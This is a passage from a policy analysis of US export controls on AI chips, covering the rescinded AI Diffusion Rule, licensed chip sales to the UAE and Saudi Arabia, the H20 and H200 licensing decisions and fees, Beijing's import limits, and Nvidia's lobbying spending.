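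Large clusters are easy to find, as Glueck said, but smugglers can buy chips in small lots. He dismissed the exemption for small orders as "essentially a null set", while Anthropic thought it dangerously generous. An order of 1,700 H100s costs about $40 million, and 30 shell companies each placing one such order could have obtained more chips than the national cap allowed. BIS required buyers to certify their totals and barred sales through distributors, but these rules would help only if someone checked the certifications.

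Glueck wrote before the final text appeared, and BIS addressed some of his complaints in it. He had expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but BIS gave them 120 and invited comments. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that SIA and SEMI, the two main trade groups for chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, had also complained in a letter to President Biden.

Some cloud companies stood to gain from the rule. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) summed up its effects as "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears" in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a SemiAnalysis report. The rule's percentage limits help to explain why. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while one with 200,000 could have placed only 14,000. The rule therefore favoured companies that already had large fleets at home over smaller ones that were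 expanding abroad. This makes it harder to argue that the chip and cloud industry had a single interest in defeating the rule.

### Why allies objected

The middle tier included close partners such as Switzerland, Israel, Mexico and Poland (Fortune, 2025). It also included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. The European Parliament (2025) scheduled a debate on the problem, and members complained that the rule divided the EU's single market into tiers.

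Under the text of the rule, a French cloud company using the exemption for allies would have had to promise not to rent a company from outside the top tier enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. It could have rented that much to a German company but not to a Polish one. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish foreign policy institute PISM expected the limits to slow the building of data centres in Poland by companies from top-tier countries. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule would disrupt plans to train models on European supercomputers.

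Two members of the European Commission responded on the day of the announcement. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The trade group DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that Washington was treating NATO allies unequally. BIS had published two tests for the top tier: whether a government guards against diversion, and whether its companies are likely to use AI in ways that serve interests shared with the United States. BIS did not explain in the rule how Portugal, for example, had failed either test.

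Other critics worried that countries might turn to China. The law firm Steptoe reported that most critics thought the rule mishandled geopolitical "swing states" and would push them towards other partners. Breaking Defense (2025) compared the danger to what had arguably happened with military drones, when American export limits left a market that Chinese makers filled. The comparison holds only if China could make enough AI chips to export them in large numbers. In early 2025 it could not supply its own laboratories, so the danger was further off than the critics implied.

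### Who wanted to keep it

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the policy would build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described it as a way to turn chip sales into diplomatic leverage, since governments and companies could get more chips by accepting American security terms.

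Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in limiting Chinese competition and keeping scarce chips in the United States, gave the fullest defence of the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that only a worldwide licence requirement could stop Chinese buyers from moving to countries without controls. The company also feared that without caps, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw the largest data centres abroad. It wanted BIS to lower the limit on small orders and to let middle-tier countries earn more chips by signing agreements against smuggling and Chinese remote access.

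Anthropic urged the government to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* expressed more doubt that the rule would work, warning that enforcing rules is harder than tightening them. BIS would have had to track chip totals for more than a hundred countries, and Anthropic itself asked for more enforcement funding.

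### How the administration set the rule aside

On 13 May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The Commerce Department promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department had issued neither by the end of 2025, and formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster noted that, in the meantime, companies did not know whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

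President Trump began a tour of the Gulf on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that day that his administration was considering letting the Emirates import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One plan before the trip had been for about 100,000 a year, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

### What the Gulf states obtained

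The preliminary agreement with the Emirates reserved a fifth of the chips for G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. American companies would operate most of the rest in Emirati data centres. In return the Emirates pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and each side was to match the other's contributions dollar for dollar, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

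Deliveries needed licences, and BIS issued them slowly.

| Date | Recipient | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The Emirates | Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year | Preliminary agreement |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its data centres in the Emirates | More than 60,000 chips by Fortune's count | Licensed |
| October 2025 | Other American-operated data centres in the Emirates | First Nvidia licences under the May agreement | Licensed |
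| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
| November 2025 | Humain, a Saudi AI company | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's licences covered more than 60,000 chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell GB300. But Microsoft announced the total as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, which works out at about 19,000 H100s. The October licences left out G42, although it was developing a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI (The National, 2025). G42 received its first approval in November, for about a third of its annual share under the May agreement.

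G42's 35,000 chips come to between 1.4 and 2.1 billion TPP, or 88,000 to 133,000 H100s, which is about two to three times the abandoned rule's cap for the whole country. The low estimate uses the TPP of 40,000 implied by Anthropic's figures for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. The high estimate uses the roughly 60,000 implied by Nvidia's specifications for the GB300, which is faster than the GB200 with 4-bit numbers. However, the rule would have let a validated company hold 1.58 billion TPP in the Emirates at the end of 2025 and 2.69 billion by the second quarter of 2026, so if G42 had passed the security review, it could have made a purchase of this size within months.

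Fortune estimated that G42's share over the life of the full agreement would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, roughly three to five times the rule's 2027 allowance for one validated company. If Washington licenses all of these chips, the agreement will allow many more exports than the rule would have, but the chips approved for G42 by November 2025 did not exceed what the rule would have allowed.

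### The security terms

The US Commerce Department announced the November approvals in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS was "engaging" with G42 and Humain about them. This suggests that officials were still working out some of the details at the time of the announcement. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the decision a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership" (The National, *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2025).

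The Star reported that some American officials thought the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions for a region with close ties to Beijing. They also thought Washington had raised the annual number of chips fivefold without getting enough in return, especially on China. Sacks replied that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips.

American ownership offers some protection, because the US government can punish an American company at home for letting chips disappear or for serving forbidden customers. It offers less protection for the fifth of the chips intended for G42. Location also matters, because a foreign government could in principle seize a data centre or cut off its power, whoever owns the machines inside.

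### Business ties between the two governments

Emirati investors did business with the families of American officials while the two governments were negotiating over chips. On 1 May 2025 World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family, announced that the Emirati fund MGX would use its digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency earns interest on the cash that backs it. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. Zach Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty, is the son of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy to the Middle East.

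The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before Trump's inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had also agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. World Liberty announced the MGX transaction itself, while the Journal's reporting made the earlier purchase public. The claim that either transaction affected the chip agreement is an allegation. The New York Times investigated the MGX investment in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The White House and World Liberty have denied any connection.

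The ties gave officials' families a financial reason to want good relations with the Emirates. But the administration also wanted Emirati investment and contracts for American cloud companies, and it openly preferred bilateral deals, so it might well have reached a similar agreement without any cryptocurrency business. Records of who proposed the increase from 100,000 chips to 500,000, and why, would be better evidence of whether the ties influenced the deal than the order of the two announcements.

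### Attempts at a wider system

The Commerce Department tried at least twice to write a broader replacement. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand, to stop chips from being diverted to China, and planned to repeal the Diffusion Rule at the same time. Malaysia soon began requiring its own permits for re-exports of American AI chips. Washington did not issue the draft that year. Instead, Mondaq reported, it reached a trade agreement under which Malaysian companies promised to buy about $150 billion of American chips and aircraft and data-centre equipment over five years. Malaysia and Thailand also signed agreements with Washington on critical minerals. The licence requirements were not introduced until the rule of November 2026.

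The other attempt became public in March 2026. Its licensing terms would have depended on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, but the department withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Basing the terms on purchase size could have avoided ranking allies, though the department would still have had to stop buyers from splitting large orders.

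The administration put more effort into promoting exports. Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, issued in April 2026, offers chosen groups help from American diplomats and possible priority in licensing. MeriTalk reported that several government lenders have started AI programmes to help developing countries pay for the packages.

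Priority licensing for the packages is awkward for the Commerce Department, because one of its agencies promotes them and another, BIS, decides whether to license them. Faster review is not necessarily weaker, but BIS would find it harder to refuse a sale that the rest of the department had endorsed.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration with partner countries on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its signatories include Israel, Singapore and the Emirates, all of which had been in the rule's middle tier. The declaration sets no limits on chips and guarantees no access to them. Singapore signed at the launch, and eleven months later BIS named it as one of five countries with an unusually high risk of diversion.

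### Whether pressure or bad design ended the rule

The rule had serious faults. It divided the European single market without a clear security reason and required a small agency to run a worldwide quota system. Morrison Foerster reports that the administration abandoned it amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Many of the protesters, including the European Commission, did not sell chips, so the opposition was much broader than Olson's theory of small, motivated groups would suggest.

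But most of these faults were easy to fix. BIS could have moved Poland, Portugal and Switzerland into the top tier by adding them to a list. It could have relaxed the security standard for ordinary data centres or raised the national cap, which it already had a way to double. The administration stopped enforcing the rule without trying any of these changes, two days before the public comment period was due to end on 15 May.

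The administration's preference for bargaining explains why it discarded the whole rule with no replacement ready better than the rule's faults do, though those faults made it easy to attack. A published quota would have fixed what the Emirates could buy and on what terms, leaving Trump less to offer in person. The change of party also mattered, since Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz had called the restriction "heavy-handed" from the start, DIGITIMES reported. Internal memos comparing an amended rule with repeal, or an assessment that BIS could not run the system, would strengthen the case that the rule was dropped because of its design.

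Dropping the Diffusion Rule is weaker evidence of political failure than the later H200 decision, because the rule was dropped before it could make chips scarcer for China. Existing controls on direct sales to China remained in force. The US government gave up a plan to make those controls harder to get around, and no one knows how well that plan would have worked.

### Whether the deals keep control

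A negotiated deal can impose conditions that a general rule cannot. Washington made G42 wait six months for its first chips under the agreement, and it can withhold later batches if the company breaks its promises. This gives the US leverage for as long as the Emirates wants newer chips. The abandoned rule offered similar leverage, because validated companies' allowances grew each quarter and they had to follow BIS's guidelines to keep their status.

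The deals are weaker in other ways. A company in Kenya or Chile could have read the rule and learned how to qualify for more chips, whereas the Gulf terms depended on what one government could offer another. Every later buyer can ask for the same treatment, and an administration that has accepted a large investment in return for chips may hesitate to stop deliveries. The deals also do not cover countries that have not signed one. Until November 2026, a smuggler who was blocked in the Emirates could have tried Malaysia instead. A worldwide licence requirement was supposed to prevent this.

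Control over the chips depends on who uses them, and a count of chips in the Gulf would show only how far the deals have spread them. BIS could settle much of the dispute by publishing the licence conditions and inspection results, including how many chips inspectors found at their recorded locations. Logs of the customers who rented computing power from G42 and Humain would matter even more, because they would show who used the chips remotely.

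## Why licences for the H20 and H200 were refused, granted and priced

Between April and December 2025, while negotiating chip deals with the Gulf states, the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 to China, allowed them again, asked for a share of the revenue, and approved exports of the much more powerful H200. At different times, officials justified these decisions by citing security, the spread of American technology, revenue, and the trade talks with Beijing.

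### Stopping and restarting the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it communicates with other chips, or a combination of the two. The October 2023 rule had set no limit on either.

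Nellis reported for Reuters that the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s because DeepSeek's cheap models were popular. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The final charge was $4.5 billion, about the same as the $4.6 billion of H20s sold that quarter, according to the results Nvidia (2025) published in May.

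By late May, as the trade war escalated, the United States had also blocked exports of chip-design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). China, which supplies about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, had halted exports of them and told its exporters to apply for licences. Washington later relaxed some of its new restrictions in the trade talks.

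In July the administration said it would license the H20 after all. Officials began reviewing applications late that month, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", and called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. He could have made the same argument in April, since the chip had not changed.

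Over the weekend of 9 August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. Trump confirmed the agreement on 11 August. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that it made national security "negotiable for the right fee". Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, told Gordon that opposition from Congress, the press and officials would probably discourage any further weakening of the controls, but four months later Trump approved the H200, a much stronger chip.

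The 15 per cent share brought in nothing at first. By 27 August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. If sales had returned to $4.6 billion a quarter, the government's share would have been about $690 million.

### The legal problem with charging for a licence

The government never put the 15 per cent share into a regulation. In an August filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia said only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia also warned that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

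The main statutory obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. The Constitution also prohibits any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo, which did not reliably reflect the harbour services an exporter used. A charge set as a percentage of revenue also depends on the value of the goods sold.

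The administration had possible answers to both the statutory and the constitutional objections. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and they would owe the money on sales, after BIS had finished considering their applications. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an H20 shipped directly from there to China is never exported from an American state, and the constitutional ban may not apply. The statutory ban is harder to avoid, because it applies wherever the chip was made and the companies were paying to get licences.

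A court could rule on the arrangement only if someone harmed by it sued. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they also wanted the licences, and the officials they would have sued could refuse their next application.

### How the 25 per cent became a tariff

In August Trump suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its Blackwell chip, but in November he decided against Blackwell sales. On 8 December he announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. He said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

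This time the government collected the money as an import duty. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that put a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. It relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff took effect on 15 January, the same day as the BIS rule on H200 licences, and used the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

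The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, public agencies, and most consumer and industrial uses. The tariff therefore falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States" (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*).

Nvidia would normally have shipped H200s directly from Asia to Chinese customers, paying no American duty. The BIS rule removed that option by offering case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). BIS also required an independent laboratory to test each shipment inside US customs territory, which seems to prevent exporters from using a foreign trade zone, where goods awaiting re-export can usually be held duty-free. The proclamation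 also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim on goods they later export.

An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore travels first from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia pays the duty and a laboratory tests a sample of the batch. It then goes back across the Pacific. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) calls this an "ingenious, but legally dubious" way around the ban on export taxes and says companies might challenge it in court.

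A challenger could argue that a duty paid almost entirely on goods bound for foreign buyers is in effect an export tax. Routing the chips through the United States may strengthen that argument, because they are now exported from an American state. The government can reply that it charges the duty when the chips arrive, under a law about imports, whatever happens to them afterwards. But its reason for the duty is awkward, because the proclamation describes imports of AI chips as a security threat when they do not help build up the American supply chain, yet BIS requires Nvidia to import such chips before selling them to China.

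### What the January 2026 rule required

AMD's advertised speed for the MI325X gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS set the 2026 limits to fit two existing chips, a reversal from 2022 and 2023, when Nvidia had adapted its chips to fit the government's limits. BIS also restricted the policy to products already on sale in the United States, so companies could not design a new chip to fall just under the limit.

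An exporter who wants case-by-case review must meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP of that product shipped for use in the United States since its launch.
- The chips must not go to military users or weapons programmes, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
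- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote customers from China, Russia and six other places.
- A laboratory based in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, must confirm the chips' specifications.

According to Lewis, CNAS estimated that the volume condition would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, based partly on about 2 million H200s already sold in the United States. The number allowed rises with American sales.

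The condition on factory capacity looked hard to meet, because TSMC could reportedly satisfy only a third of demand for its most advanced production. But Nvidia was reported to have 700,000 finished H200s in stock in January 2026, and selling those would not by itself take capacity from anyone.

BIS can check the chips much more easily than it can check the customers. The laboratory examines a sample in the United States, but BIS relies largely on the owner's promises about what happens later in a Chinese data centre. BIS says it will confirm exporters' statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", without naming any. The testing could catch an exporter who tried to pass off a stronger chip as an H200, but it could not reveal whether a customer had rented computing power to the Chinese military.

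Kessler said in the BIS announcement (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions show that officials considered security and American supply when they wrote the rule. But Trump had announced the sales and the fee five weeks earlier, so the rule is better evidence of how officials carried out his decision than of why he made it.

### What the licence records show

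On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published records of the licence applications. The 2018 export control law normally keeps such information confidential but allows Congress to release it in the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

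Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gave figures for four of the buyers.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17 per cent |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9 per cent |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5 per cent |
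| BYD | 4,000 | less than 1 per cent |
| All others | about 608,000 | 69 per cent |

All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire found it "astonishing" that such companies had received more than 30 per cent of the chips, and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). However, his percentage refers to approvals, not deliveries, and some of the companies joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule excludes military users as defined in the export regulations, and that definition differs from the Pentagon's criteria for its list.

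By contrast, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four showed that BIS was not letting everything through "willy nilly". But the approved total is within about 2 per cent of CNAS's estimate of what the volume limit would allow. BIS may have granted requests until it reached the limit, in which case the low approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully it examined the buyers. The estimate is rough and the mix of Nvidia and AMD chips affects it, so the match may be a coincidence. BIS could settle this by publishing why it refused or reduced each request.

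Some requests were very large. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS approved about a third of that number for Tencent over the whole period.

Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called "fake companies" and suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found empty offices and links to sanctioned firms. Every application from Nvidia and AMD nevertheless rated the risk of diversion as "low". Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales to the two companies, but he said it would be a tremendous concern if it had.

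The records also do not show how many chips reached China. They list the licences as "approved, not shipped", but BIS compiled its summary on 11 May, six months before Mast released it. The summary also does not show how many chips BIS licensed after that date. BIS said it consults several agencies on each decision. Their written advice would show whether any of them objected and whether BIS overruled them.

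### How Beijing limited the sales

Nvidia needed China's acceptance as well as American approval. In August 2025 Chinese officials warned companies doing government-related work against using its chips, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was neither advanced nor safe. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had suggested that American chips could carry location tracking to prevent smuggling. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 posed security risks, and the company insisted its chips had no "kill switches and back doors".

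Ray Wang, a chip researcher at the Futurum Group, predicted that official guidance would not stop private Chinese companies from buying, because they badly needed the chips. He was right about their need but underestimated how far the government would go. Lewis reports that China later banned H20 imports and, in early 2026, blocked the H200 "unless necessary".

Nvidia said on 25 February 2026 that it had received its first licence to export a small number of H200s to China but did not know whether Beijing would allow them in, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By July, Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities to train models. The total might be below 200,000, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference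 where possible.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips in recent months. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if Nvidia had licences for these chips, Washington had already approved their export to China, and Beijing controlled whether they added to the country's computing power.

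The Hong Kong stock is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that would be about 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stock as sold, some chips may have come from other sellers, or the sources may have overestimated the number. Customs records would help explain the discrepancy, because every licensed H200 should have passed through the United States and been charged the tariff.

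Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export limits. At list prices, these orders were worth over $35 billion, many times Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips in the October quarter.

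On 17 November 2026 Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she did not explain why. Beijing's limits are one likely reason. Another may be that more sales to China would have brought more political trouble, since she spoke a week after Huang's resignation and a day after the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access. Nvidia's inventory figures and its correspondence with Chinese buyers would help show which reason mattered more.

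### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The clearest trade of an export control for a Chinese concession involved a rule about companies, not chips. BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It suspended the rule on 10 November as part of a truce with China.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension, which was due to end on 9 November 2026, until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no security reason in the notice, such as a reduced risk from subsidiaries. It also put off considering the public comments on the original rule until a later rule-making.

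China matched the American extension. On the day it took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two more months (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). It also extended its suspension of some tariffs and port fees. The two governments had held a video call on trade three days earlier (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

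On 24 November, five days after the American rule on remote access took effect, China extended the suspension of another measure, a near-total ban on selling the United States products related to gallium, germanium and antimony. The extension lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The American rule had not ended the truce, at least in its first week.

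### Security, revenue or bargaining

The order of events is the best public evidence of why Washington changed course, since the government has not published its deliberations.

| Date | American decision | Trade relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Trade war escalating |
| July 2025 | Promises H20 licences | Talks over rare-earth magnets |
| August 2025 | Asks for 15 per cent of revenue | Truce in place |
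| 10 November 2025 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | China suspends its own controls |
| 8 December 2025 | Approves the H200 for a 25 per cent fee | Weeks after a Trump–Xi summit |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the Affiliates Rule suspension | China extends its own suspensions |
| 16 November 2026 | Announces limits on remote access | Trump's visit to China due that week |

Security concerns explain the April 2025 decision well. The H20 was good at running models, Chinese orders were growing, and the new requirement covered the features that the earlier limits had missed. Security concerns explain the later relaxations much less well. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, officials needed new evidence to judge it safe in July. By December they were willing to allow sales of a chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP, though Chinese chips had not improved nearly that much in five months.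 The administration could still have sincerely believed, as Kessler and Lutnick argued, that keeping Chinese developers on American hardware was worth the risk. But because the H20 itself had not changed, that would be a change in the administration's goal.

Revenue cannot easily explain the July reversal, because the administration agreed on its 15 per cent share only in August. Wang called the share an add-on to a decision already made in the trade talks. In December the fee was part of the announcement, so revenue could have been a motive, but the sums make that doubtful. Lewis cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the H200 fee would raise $6.5 billion, or 0.13 per cent of American tax revenue. A 25 per cent duty on the $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter would have raised about $600 million. A government that mainly wanted money would also have had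 reason to approve more than a quarter of the chips requested. The fee may have mattered more politically, because it let Trump present the sales as a benefit to taxpayers.

Trade bargaining fits the H20 reversal and the Affiliates Rule best. Lutnick openly connected the H20 to magnets, and the US suspended the Affiliates Rule, then extended the suspension, alongside matching Chinese measures. The H200 is harder to explain this way. Trump approved it after meeting Xi, but Doshi said China had never asked for it, and Beijing then kept most of the chips out. If Beijing had bargained for the H200, it would have had little reason to keep it out, unless it was holding out for Blackwell, as some experts quoted by Lewis suspected. Reuters noted that the approval followed months of lobbying by Huang, who could have persuaded Trump whether or not Beijing wanted the chips.

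Which explanation is right affects when controls are most likely to be relaxed again. If bargaining drove the earlier relaxations, that will be when China has something American industry urgently needs. If revenue did, it will be when expected sales are largest. If officials sincerely changed their minds about security, future controls would depend less on either, and the relaxations would be harder to call a political failure.

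The strongest evidence for the security explanation would be a security assessment of the H200, completed before 8 December 2025, that included the agencies' objections and the answers to them. Notes from the Trump–Xi summit would show whether either side raised the chip. Drafts of the December announcement would show whether officials settled on the fee before or after deciding to allow the sales. A court ruling against the tariff would also help, because the government would then have to decide whether to keep licensing the H200 without being paid.

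An earlier test will come on 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the Affiliates Rule expires. If BIS again extends the suspension in step with Beijing and without giving a security reason, the rule will be hard to see as anything but part of the trade negotiations.

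## How much industry lobbying changed the rules

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost eightfold in 2025. Many observers credited the lobbying when Washington halted the AI Diffusion Rule that year and agreed to let the company sell China first the H20 chip and then the H200. The lobbying probably affected some of these decisions, but Nvidia lost several other fights, and in Congress it defeated companies that spend far more on lobbying.

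### What Nvidia spent

Organisations that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of those reports by the political reform group Issue One, puts NVIDIA's spending at $640,000 for 2024. Its running total implies that the company spent about $600,000 in the thirteen months before that. The 2025 figure comes from *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026), and the latest figure comes from NVIDIA's own report (NVIDIA, 2026).

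| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to December 2023 | about $600,000 |
| 2024 | $640,000 |
| 2025 | $4.97 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |

Issue One's own total for Nvidia's 2025 lobbying is $4.95 million. A revision may explain the difference, since Quiver Quantitative, a data company, listed Nvidia's fourth-quarter spending as $1.44 million in one notice and $1.46 million in another. An outside firm also reported receiving $120,000 from Nvidia that quarter (U.S. Senate, 2026), but Nvidia's total should already include such payments.

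Nvidia spent $3.46 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put the company's third-quarter spending at $1.9 million. By these figures, more than half of the nine-month total came in the third quarter, much of it too late to affect the July decision on the H20.

These sums are small compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in a single quarter, and the 2025 lobbying total was about 0.1 per cent of that, so lobbying was worth paying for even if it had little chance of success.

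CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) described a larger effort, worth nearly $10.5 million, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run. Part of it went through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), where he was a longtime board member. The SIA spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026). Adding Nvidia's $4.97 million brings the total to about $6.8 million. Pritchard could not find the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. The SIA also lobbies on other subjects, such as research funding, so not all of its $1.8 million went to lobbying on China.

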